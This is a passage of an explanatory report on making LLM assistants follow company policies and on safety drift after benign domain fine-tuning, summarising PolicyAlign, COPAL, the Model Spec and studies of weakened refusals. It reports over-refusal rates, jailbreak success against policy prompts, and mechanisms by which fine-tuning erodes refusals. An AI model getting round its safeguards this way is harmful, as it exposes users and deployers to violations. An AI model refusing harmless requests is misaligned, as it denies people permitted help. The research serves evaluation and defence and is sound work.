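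The Framers also produce short scenarios that comply with a policy, break it, or leave out a fact needed to decide. In one compliant scenario, a friend asks an IBM employee about a confidential deal and she politely declines to answer. A matching scenario in which she answers would break the policy. Such pairs show a model where a rule's boundary lies, and the scenarios with a missing fact can teach it to ask for more information.

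The Instructors stage starts with supervised fine-tuning. If a document contains competing values, developers can train a reward model for each value to score answers, weight the scores, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model on the combined score.

In the Auditors stage, testers first run a small set of curated cases. They then try to provoke failures, and send each prompt to both the tuned model and an untuned one. If only the tuned model follows the policy, the training has helped. If both follow it, the prompt was too easy, and if both fail, the model needs more or better examples. If the untuned model answers better, the training data may be poor or values may conflict. Testing continues for as long as people use the application.

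The researchers demonstrated the design on one of IBM's Granite models. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the tuned and untuned versions retrieved documents. They described the results for three prompts. In one, an employee asks what inside information about an IBM venture fund he can send to his brother, who runs a start-up. The untuned model's response defined inside information but didn't answer the question, while the tuned model's response was "None", with an explanation.

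The examples show the intended change in behaviour, but the researchers reported no compliance rate, over-refusal rate or test of general ability. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so the demonstration provides no evidence about weighting competing values.

### PolicyAlign

*PolicyAlign*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Alibaba and two universities, describes a training method that needs no model answers. A model often behaves better when a policy is in its input, and the method trains it to behave that way without the policy.

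First, a strong model such as GPT-5.4 uses the policy to generate requests that would lead an assistant to break it. The requests vary in type of violation, severity and wording. Some are useless for training because the model being trained already handles them correctly, so the researchers rank the requests by how much the policy changes that model's behaviour.

They do this with two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the policy and the request, while the student sees only the request. Each writes an answer, and the researchers calculate how probable each answer is under the student. The policy sensitivity score is

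$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_T \mid x)$$

where *x* is the request, *y*S is the student's answer, *y*T is the teacher's, and $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token under the student.

Suppose a bank's policy forbids personal investment advice, and a customer asks which fund to choose for his pension. The student recommends a fund, giving its tokens a typical probability of 0.6, or an average log-probability of −0.51. The teacher explains the types of fund and offers an appointment with an adviser. The student gives the tokens of the teacher's answer a typical probability of 0.05, or an average log-probability of −3.00. The score is the difference, about 2.5. For a request that the student already declines, the two probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of 0.18. The researchers keep only the highest-scoring requests.

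Next comes distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The student writes an answer to each request, and at every token the training compares its probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, which still sees the policy. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x, C)\big)\right]$$

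Here π_θ is the student, π_ref is the teacher, *C* is the policy, and ŷ is the student's answer. *D*KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It adds up *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible tokens, where *p* is the student's probability and *q* is the teacher's.

Suppose the reply about pensions can begin in only two ways, by starting a recommendation or by declining. The student assigns these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the teacher assigns 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or 1.76. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04.

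This is the reverse form of the divergence, because it weights each token by the student's probability. It heavily penalises the student for text that it is likely to write and the teacher is not, but does not require it to reproduce every acceptable wording. The forward form weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities and would push the student to cover all those wordings.

The student learns from its own answers, so training changes the text it would otherwise have produced. The *Index SLM Technical Report* found a similar advantage in training on a model's own refusals instead of refusals written by people. The teacher's weights also change, slowly following the student's.

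The researchers compared the trained models with the original ones, with the same models given the policy in the system prompt, and with models fine-tuned on safe answers from the data generator. The general policy came from a US government framework for managing AI risk. The table shows the results for two Qwen 2.5 models. Attack success is averaged over four collections of harmful requests. The next column shows the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model fully answered, and the last shows the average score on knowledge, science and mathematics tests.

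| Model and method | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Policy in prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 23.9% | 96.4% | 51.8 |
| Policy in prompt | 7.5% | 82.4% | 50.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 80.0% | 46.7 |
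| PolicyAlign | 3.0% | 90.4% | 52.1 |

PolicyAlign made models only slightly safer than supervised fine-tuning did. Its main advantage was that the models kept their general ability and wrongly refused fewer requests, though they still refused more than the original models.

Putting the policy in the prompt worked almost as well as training when people asked for harmful help directly. With the policy in its prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model answered less than 0.4% of the direct requests in each of two collections. Training worked better against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety rules. On one collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 43.2% with the policy in the prompt and 15.4% after PolicyAlign training. The prompt was much more effective in the 14-billion-parameter model, so training might add less to the largest models, which the study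 did not test.

With the same training budget, the 7-billion-parameter model resisted 87.6% of attacks in one jailbreak collection when the researchers selected training requests by sensitivity score, compared with 74.1% when they chose requests at random.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with professional codes from the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association and the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals. GPT-4o rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. On the main test in each field, training lowered the average rating from 1.75 to 1.10 in medicine, from 3.94 to 2.08 in law and from 4.29 to 2.21 in finance. The legal and financial models therefore still gave some harmful answers.

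In finance, accuracy on company reports stayed at 42% with PolicyAlign, and the model answered 99.3% of harmless requests. With supervised fine-tuning, these figures were 35.3% and 85.6%. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3% with PolicyAlign and to 46.0% with supervised fine-tuning.

These tests covered single written requests, not long conversations in which a user gradually pushes a model towards a violation. The researchers had also rewritten the professional codes as clear instructions, and they acknowledge that real policies may be longer, more ambiguous and partly overlapping. PolicyAlign trains only on requests that invite a violation, but a bank may have positive duties that apply to ordinary requests, such as quoting the annual interest rate whenever it mentions a loan. The training data would not contain those requests.

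### Keeping rules in the prompt or training them in

A change to the system prompt takes effect at the next request, whereas training with PolicyAlign took about 10 hours on a single high-end processor for a 7-billion-parameter model and 16 hours for a 14-billion-parameter one. Those are short training runs, but the bank would also have to generate new requests, then retest and approve the model. A fraud warning that must take effect the same day should therefore go in the prompt.

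The case for training is stronger when users try to get around a rule. They can argue against the assistant's instructions or bury them in a long story, and the jailbreak results show how often this works on small models. Even after training, 15.4% of the attacks in the harder collection succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model.

Another drawback of putting the rules in the prompt is their length. IBM's conduct guide would add roughly 15,000 tokens to every request, assuming 1.3 tokens per word. *PolicyAlign* argues that models follow a policy less reliably as it grows longer and more complex, although its experiments did not vary policy length. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their prompts to avoid overloading the model's input. An application could retrieve only the rules relevant to each request, but the search could miss a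 prohibition that applies.

Rules in a prompt are easier to audit than rules trained into a model. The bank can show an auditor the exact wording in force on a given day and who approved it, although this does not prove that the model obeyed. Nobody can read a rule from a model's weights, so a bank that trains rules in has to keep, for each version of the model, the version of the policy, the examples made from it and the test results.

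A sensible approach is to train the model to follow lasting prohibitions that people are likely to try to bypass, and to keep short or frequently changing rules in the prompt. Some prohibitions could be both trained in and included in the prompt. *PolicyAlign* tested its trained models without the policy in the prompt, so its results do not show how much doing both would help.

Training also requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service from the provider. Without either, a deployer has to rely on the prompt and on controls outside the model, such as a guard model that takes the policy as input.

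### When several rules apply at once

A customer's question usually involves more than one rule. Suppose a woman writes to the bank, "I'm helping my mother with her account. What does going overdrawn cost, and is she overdrawn now?" The assistant may quote the fee to anyone, but it must not reveal the mother's balance without authorisation. Unless the daughter is authorised, it should answer only the first question.

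Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 anonymised exchanges from one company's working chatbots. Human reviewers found that 476 involved more than one policy. The chatbots handled 29.0% of these incorrectly, compared with 9.4% of those involving a single policy. Exchanges involving more than one policy accounted for 79% of all errors.

To study the problem under controlled conditions, the researchers built a testing system called COPAL. It breaks each company rule into clauses, each with a trigger (the situation in which it applies), a scope (the part of the answer it governs) and an effect (such as permitting, prohibiting or requiring a check first). COPAL then looks for clauses that one realistic request could trigger together and groups these combinations into four patterns. The table gives a banking example of each pattern, with the lowest and highest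 error rates among the nine models tested.

| Pattern | Banking example | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the allowed part and omit the rest | Describe a fund without recommending it | 13.2–46.4% |
| Meet a condition before answering | Check identity before giving a balance | 17.9–57.0% |
| Reveal some details and withhold others | Confirm that a payment was blocked without describing the fraud checks | 13.1–50.9% |
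| Hand the request over | Stop a standard refund and pass the case to staff | 17.0–53.3% |

For each combination, GPT-5.5 wrote requests designed to lead a chatbot to satisfy one rule while breaking another. Every request came with a handling contract, a list of what the answer must include and what it must avoid. An answer counted as an error if it left out any required item or contained any forbidden one. For the question about the mother's account, the contract would require the answer to state the overdraft fee and ask for authorisation, and would forbid it from giving the balance.

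The researchers used this method to create 30 simulated companies in different industries, with 882 rules and 900 test requests. They put all of each company's rules in the system prompt and tested nine models released between late 2025 and spring 2026. On average, the models mishandled 33.1% of the requests, though newer models may do better. Error rates ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

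Models made far fewer errors when the same rules applied separately. For five of the models, the researchers split each request into simpler ones that triggered one clause each. The average error rate was 3.0% on the simpler requests and 31.1% on the originals. If a model had a 3% chance of mishandling each of three rules, and the mistakes were independent, it would fail about 8.7% of the time (1 − 0.97³). The extra errors therefore seem to come from working out how the rules affect each other. Longer requests were barely harder, and the error rate was only 1.3% when a request involved several rules that did not affect each other.

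A common mistake was to give the right information before completing a required check. On requests designed to tempt a model into doing this, 55.2% of the answers were wrong. A bank that tests only whether its assistant knows the identity-check rule could easily miss this mistake.

COPAL deliberately selects difficult requests, so the 33.1% figure is not the failure rate for ordinary customers. When the researchers gave the request writer only the raw rules, two test models failed 4.0% of the resulting requests, compared with 31.9% of COPAL's. The exchanges from working chatbots are better evidence that the problem occurs in normal use. In a small further test, three American city governments' public chatbots failed 44 of 90 COPAL requests.

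The automated judge also missed 30.4% of the errors that human reviewers found in 200 answers, and it wrongly flagged 4.7% of the correct answers. Correcting the main result for these mistakes gives an estimated error rate of about 44%, but the estimate is rough because the 200 answers were not a random sample. When the judge was given the full rule book instead of the contract, it found only 26.1% of the errors. A company that asks a model to check conversations against its entire rule book may therefore miss most of the violations.

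Liu and colleagues tested only models that were given rules in their prompts. *PolicyAlign* tested harmful and harmless requests separately, but not requests that combined the two. Neither study shows whether training on policies would reduce these errors.

### Contradictory rules and the provider's limits

Every COPAL request has at least one answer that satisfies all the rules, but real rules can be impossible to satisfy together. A bank's marketing department might require every reply to mention a new savings account, while its complaints department forbids selling to customers who are complaining. Training can't determine which rule should take precedence, so the bank has to decide. It can then write the order of precedence into the prompt or use it to choose training examples.

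The provider also has rules, some of which take precedence over the deployer's. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. This version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

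The Spec sets out a chain of command for instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Only the Spec can contain root-level rules, which nobody further down the chain can override. Users can explicitly override user-level principles. Below these are guidelines, weak defaults that give way when the context implies that someone wants something else.

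A bank using an OpenAI model can therefore forbid its assistant to discuss rival banks, because this narrows what the assistant does without crossing a boundary, but the bank's system prompt cannot authorise everything. The new version puts more emphasis on protecting private information and preventing lawbreaking as reasons for root-level rules, so the model should refuse to give one customer's details to another even if the prompt instructs it to. The model may also resist a lender's request to weigh protected attributes such as ethnicity.

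A revision can also change behaviour that a deployer relied on. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in October, so a bank that depended on the default tone may now need its own rule. OpenAI also moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although he cites an AI model's judgement that it makes no functional difference. A bank whose assistant can alter accounts has good reason to write its own stricter rule.

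Under the new Spec, models should also follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, including those from developers. This helps in situations that a rule's writer did not anticipate. If the bank tells its assistant to discuss only banking and a customer describes a medical emergency, withholding the emergency number would not serve the rule's purpose. But following the spirit of instructions also makes behaviour harder to predict, because the model has to infer what the developer meant. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves readers and models with little guidance on difficult cases. The same criticism could apply to a company's own policy if its examples cover only clear violations.

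A model may not fully follow its published specification. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Deployers therefore need to test the boundaries that matter to their application, and retest them when the provider changes the model or the Spec.

### A shared format for policies

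Lawyers usually write a policy, developers turn it into prompts or training data, and auditors check the result. If each group works from its own version, the model may learn a different rule from the one the lawyers approved.

Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, propose a common format to prevent this. The tools come from IBM, and one of the researchers, Kush Varshney, also worked on Alignment Studio. Each policy is a file in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and software can read. The bank's rule about competitors might look like this:

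```yaml
risk_group: competitor_products
risk_group_id: 20
description: Questions about products from other banks
policy_version: v1.0
risks:
  - risk: recommend_competitor
    risk_id: 20.1
    description: Requests to name a rival's account
    reason_denial: COMPETITOR_PRODUCT
    short_reply_type: POLITE_REDIRECT
    exception: COMPETITOR_EXCEPTION
    policy:
      reply_cannot_contain:
        - Names of accounts at other banks
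      reply_may_contain:
        - Details of the bank's own savings accounts
```

The last two lists contain the substance of the rule. Other reply types include refusing fully, answering only the safe parts of a request, and transferring to a person. The exception is a code that the application can log or pass to another program when someone crosses the boundary.

The same structure can hold opposite rules for different places. In one example, a tourism assistant works where adults may drink alcohol. It must not help minors obtain beer, but it may state the legal drinking age. Another file, for a place that bans alcohol, forbids giving any information about alcoholic drinks but allows suggesting alternatives.

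Developers can use a policy file to produce training data. A model writes requests that would break the policy, and software removes near-duplicates. A guard model then keeps only the requests it judges unsafe, which helps to avoid teaching a model to refuse harmless ones. Next, a model writes a reply to each request, based on the content the policy permits, and the guard model discards any unsafe replies. The resulting data contains no harmless requests that the model should answer, so developers need to add those from elsewhere. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on such data but gave no figures for how well the models complied with the policy.

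Version numbers make the files useful to auditors. When IBM Research sought certification of its Granite development process under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, it had to show how its policies had changed. The versions also helped it track which definitions had produced which datasets.

The researchers tried the format with two small groups. In the first, five specialists in law, security and AI revised policies for 102 risks, and a sixth person with authority in the organisation decided which to approve. The specialists cut the list to 80, largely by merging duplicates. In the second, three lawyers wrote a new policy from scratch. They understood the format easily but copied the file into Word to edit it. Both groups mostly ignored the fields for versions, exceptions and reply types, which the researchers suggest developers can fill in later. That may work for a field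 such as an exception code, but whether an assistant refuses a request or passes it to a person is often part of the policy.

Finding overlaps was time-consuming, so the researchers built a tool that compares policies on similar topics. It flags content that one policy permits and another forbids, and subjects for which policies specify different reply types. Experts still have to check its findings. The format has no field to show which policy takes precedence, so the bank in the savings-account example would have to record its decision elsewhere.

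## How domain adaptation changes a model's safety

Fine-tuning a bank's assistant on customer conversations can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if none of the conversations are harmful. A change in measured safety after fine-tuning, in either direction, is called safety drift. Papers on drift often call the model before fine-tuning the "base model", but it is usually a finished assistant with safety training, so "original model" is clearer.

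### Weaker refusals after harmless training

The finding goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general datasets of instructions with helpful answers. They trained each model on the data once, using the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

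Training on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on Dolly raised it slightly less, to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively. Teaching Llama 2 to discuss images raised its rate from zero to 18.8%. Safety declined unevenly across categories, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker ones. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered these subjects less well, but could not rule out the pretraining text as a cause.

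In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that had no safety-related questions. They trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset. In every combination, the fine-tuned models answered substantially more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench than the original model did.

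By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through the company's online service. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after customers' training, and a safety evaluation appeared in the service's log. The 2023 result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore a poor guide to what a provider's fine-tuning service does now. A firm that downloads a model's weights and trains them itself gets no such safety measures from the provider.

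### Medical, legal and financial models

Alpaca and Dolly are general datasets, but training on specialised data can have the same effect. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its accuracy on medical exam questions changed little, from 52.5% to 50.6%. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and a hospital that tested only medical accuracy would have missed this drop. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* found far fewer firm refusals after training on booking-support messages, especially when the messages contained personal data.

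Larger models can also become less safe after domain adaptation. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations, and includes two II-Medical models, which their developers fine-tuned from Qwen3. Qwen3 8B scored 5.60 for safety, where higher is safer, and its medical version scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters the scores were 6.40 and 4.85, so the large medical model scored below the small general one.

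Safety in a clinic involves more than refusal. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B did worse than the original model on all six measures tested, which covered areas such as emotional pressure, contradictory information and fairness between demographic groups.

Those studies each isolate the effect of medical training in only one or two pairs of models, and a wider comparison found less uniform results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* paired 14 medical models with their general counterparts and gave each model 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room. Seven of the 14 medical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts. The medical models' average violation rate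 was 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

Adaptation made some models safer and others less safe. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Many of the medical models descend from Llama, and the Llama models in this test had an average violation rate of 80.7%, which left more room to improve than to get worse.

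*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones and others adapted under controlled conditions. Harmless fine-tuning caused large and varied changes in safety, and models often improved on one safety test while getting worse on another. Some of the disagreement between the medical studies may therefore arise because their tests measure different things.

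*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) compared three domains by training LoRA adapters for three small models on public healthcare, legal and financial datasets, with three runs for each combination. It measured attack success on 200 HarmBench requests and truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit fluent but false answers. The table gives averages over the three runs.

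| Model and measure | Original | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, attack success | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, TruthfulQA score | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, attack success | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA score | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| TinyLlama 1B, attack success | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama 1B, TruthfulQA score | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

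Gemma 2 became less safe and less truthful after healthcare training, but legal training barely affected it. Llama 3.2 became slightly more truthful after legal and financial training, though it also refused slightly less. TinyLlama refused nothing even before training, so its refusals could not fall. Paramkusham also trained versions on data with misleading statements inserted, but the statements made no consistent difference. Attack success for Gemma and Llama rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and kind of data, by an average of 3.3 points. That is much less than the 29.5-point fall in refusals in *SafeTune*'s clinical assistant. The Gemma and Llama models were smaller than that assistant and trained more on exam questions and short labelled texts than on conversations, but neither study tested whether these differences explain the gap.

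### Why harmless training might weaken refusals

One explanation is forgetting. Refusals share weights with everything else a model has learned, so new training may overwrite them. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.2 1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then training it on those answers. The training procedure was the same as before, but the data contained little that was new to the model, and safety suffered far less. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one pass through the data but ended slightly less safe than it began.

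This is good evidence that unfamiliar answers, rather than the mechanics of LoRA, cause most of the loss. It also fits the *Index SLM Technical Report*'s results with refusals in a model's own words.

More training does not always make a model less safe, as it should if the model were simply forgetting. Over five passes, Fraser and colleagues saw the rate of harmful answers rise or stay level. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that safety usually fell in the first two passes and then partly recovered, although they were training on tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. They could not explain the recovery, but part of it may come from how they measured safety. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted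 answers that a guard model judged harmful. For the smallest Llama model, those two measures often moved in opposite directions.

Fine-tuning may also weaken safety by changing how answers begin. Paramkusham cites later work by Qi and colleagues, which found that safety training often mainly affects the first few tokens. A model that has written "I can't help with" will almost certainly complete the refusal, while one that has written "The first step is" will probably continue with the instructions. Nearly every example in a domain dataset starts by answering, so fine-tuning makes the model more likely to start that way too. If the chance of opening with a refusal fell from 98% to 80%, harmful answers could rise from 2% to 20% even if what the model has learned about danger hadn't changed.

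Fraser and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues that is consistent with this account. In that work, harmless examples containing lists or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety most, which suggests that an answer's form matters as well as its content.

Safety drift can spread to languages absent from the fine-tuning data, which is hard to explain by a change in how the model opens its answers. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless rows in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard model flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers to harmful requests and 17.9% of the tuned model's. Training without the Korean rows still raised the rate to about 18%. For the explanation to hold, a habit learned in English or Chinese would have to carry over to Korean through something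 the languages share inside the model.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that guardrails weaken more when the fine-tuning data is similar to the data the provider used for safety training. This looks like the reverse of the forgetting result, in which unfamiliar data caused the damage.

The two results may be compatible, because they compare the domain data with different things. A conversation in which a customer asks an employee how a scam works could closely resemble the provider's safety examples in subject, while the employee's frank answer is unlike anything the model would have written. Such an example might be risky for both reasons. Few adapters could check for the resemblance, because providers seldom release their safety data.

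The last explanation is geometric. Fine-tuning moves the weights some distance in some direction, and safety may depend much more on the direction than on the distance. Suppose, as a simplification, that refusal depended on a single direction in the space of weights. A change of length *d* at an angle θ to that direction would then move the model along it by

$$d \cos\theta$$

The rank-16 LoRA adapter in the earlier example has 131,072 trainable parameters, so the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√131,072, or 0.003. A random change to the adapter would therefore hardly affect refusal. A change of the same size that has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction that affects refusal would have about 36 times as much effect.

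Nikkumbh and colleagues compared a fine-tuning update with two random updates of the same size in every part of the network. The random updates changed the flagged rate in Korean by 0.3 points in either direction, while the real update from the same training run raised it by 14.1 points. The size of the update therefore cannot explain the drift. The experiment does not show that fine-tuning affects safety in particular, since a random update probably wouldn't teach the model anything else either.

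Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found that the size of the shift in a model's internal activations is a poor guide to how much its safety changes. Training in languages other than English often shifted activations less than English training did, but it usually changed safety more. Small shifts made the Llama models more compliant and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models more likely to refuse.

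Researchers disagree about how the directions that matter for safety relate to the rest of the model. Hawkins and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who place safety in a small set of directions that ordinary training easily disturbs. Paramkusham cites Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that such directions cannot be cleanly separated from those that support general ability. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a developer could protect safety by keeping updates away from a few directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding implies that this would also limit what the model can learn, a problem for several proposed repair methods.

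Hawkins and colleagues also cite evidence from Bach and colleagues that fine-tuning shifts the structures behind safety without erasing them. This would suggest that the model does not literally forget its safety training, and would make it less surprising that safety can recover in later training. None of these accounts yet predicts whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will make it more or less safe.

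### Random variation between training runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models that differ in safety if they use different random seeds. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of examples. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, Llama 3.2 1B trained on Dolly answered 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

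Paramkusham saw a much larger spread between runs after mixing general conversations into Gemma 2's financial training data to preserve safety. The three runs had attack success rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. A researcher who trained the model only once could have recommended the method or warned against it, depending on the run.

A single model's safety scores also vary between repeated tests. Most applications choose words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Fraser and colleagues found that scores usually varied more after fine-tuning. Given the same request to insult Asian students, one tuned model rebuked the user on one attempt and wrote racist remarks on another. A higher temperature made the tuned Llama models answer more harmful requests on average, but had no clear effect on the tuned Mistral models.

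Measuring a small change reliably also takes a large test. In a test of 200 requests, the average rise of 3.3 points that Paramkusham reports is fewer than seven answers. A single run could easily vary by that many by chance, so the rise is believable mainly because it appeared in nearly every combination.

### Judges, languages and lost ability

Scoring errors can make an adapted model look less safe than it is. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot". After legal training, Llama 3.2 wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the scoring software matched only straight ones, so it counted these refusals as successful attacks. The measured attack success rate was 70.2%, and it fell to 10.2% once the scoring treated both apostrophes alike.

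Trained judges can disagree because they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same answers with two judges: the SORRY-Bench judge, which classifies whether the model complied, and Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, which classifies whether the answer is harmful. Compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with safe information. Compliant answers also differ in how bad they are. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, one model tuned by Fraser and colleagues produced a string of obscenities and another wrote a bland remark about the economy, but the judge counted both as compliance.

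Fine-tuning made Tiny Aya's Korean answers less safe, but the guard model's figure exaggerated the change. To check the guard against human judgement, Nikkumbh and colleagues had native Korean speakers read the answers without knowing which version had written them. Three readers from outside the team each found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, but their increases were only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's. One of the researchers, also reading blind, found no statistically significant increase. The guard also flagged the tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests 5.5 percentage points more often, so a change in style probably explains part of the increase it measured. Subtracting those 5.5 points from the overall rise of 12.7 leaves 7.2.

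In English, the same guard detected no change in the share of unsafe answers, so a developer who tested Tiny Aya only in English would have missed the problem. Hawkins and colleagues found such gaps between languages in a study of nine languages and 357 models. Most of the models were made by fine-tuning six small models on translations of the same 1,000 harmless examples. After Portuguese training, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Most non-English training made the same model comply less in English. A bank that serves customers in several languages therefore has to test in each of them, and needs native speakers to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

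A model can also look safer because it has become less capable overall. Giving instructions for a crime takes some competence, so a model that produces muddled text will fail at harmful tasks as well as useful ones. In Hawkins and colleagues' study, fine-tuning made Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, comply with fewer harmful requests in most languages. But it also complied with fewer harmless ones, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the model. Qi and colleagues similarly suggested that longer training did not always raise harmfulness because an overfitted model may answer harmful questions badly too.

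A different judge can rate a model as more harmful when it has only lost the ability to answer properly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct output is one letter. The tuned models then answered many safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard classified many of those answers as unsafe. For the version with the best science score, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. A single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request, so much of that rise is probably due to misclassification. A developer can catch both kinds of mistake by reading some of the answers and by testing harmless requests alongside the harmful ones.

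Capability scores cannot replace a safety test. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in general knowledge scores and changes in safety. Compliance with harmful requests rose in both Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, but knowledge scores rose in Gemma and fell in Llama.

### A case in which two benchmarks disagree

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The most accurate fine-tuned version solved 68.5% of the test problems, compared with 45.9% for the original model.

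They then checked safety with several collections of harmful requests, using Llama Guard as the judge for all of them. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories, from terrorism to unqualified medical and financial advice. BeaverTails-Intent has 500 requests, which the researchers selected because another model had classified the user's intent as clearly harmful. After the final pass, the model gave a much smaller share of harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench, but a larger share on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who ran only one of these two tests would conclude that mathematics training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on the test.

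Combining the tests into one average can hide the change that matters most. Suppose a bank's assistant gives harmful answers to 44 of 440 requests in one test and 10 of 500 in another, where the requests have clearly harmful intent. After fine-tuning, it gives 22 and 32. The combined rate stays at 5.7% (54 of 940), but the assistant has become more than three times as likely to help people with clearly harmful intent. The bank should report the two results separately and decide which kind of request its customers, and the criminals who target them, are likely to send.

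### What the original model's scores can tell an adapter

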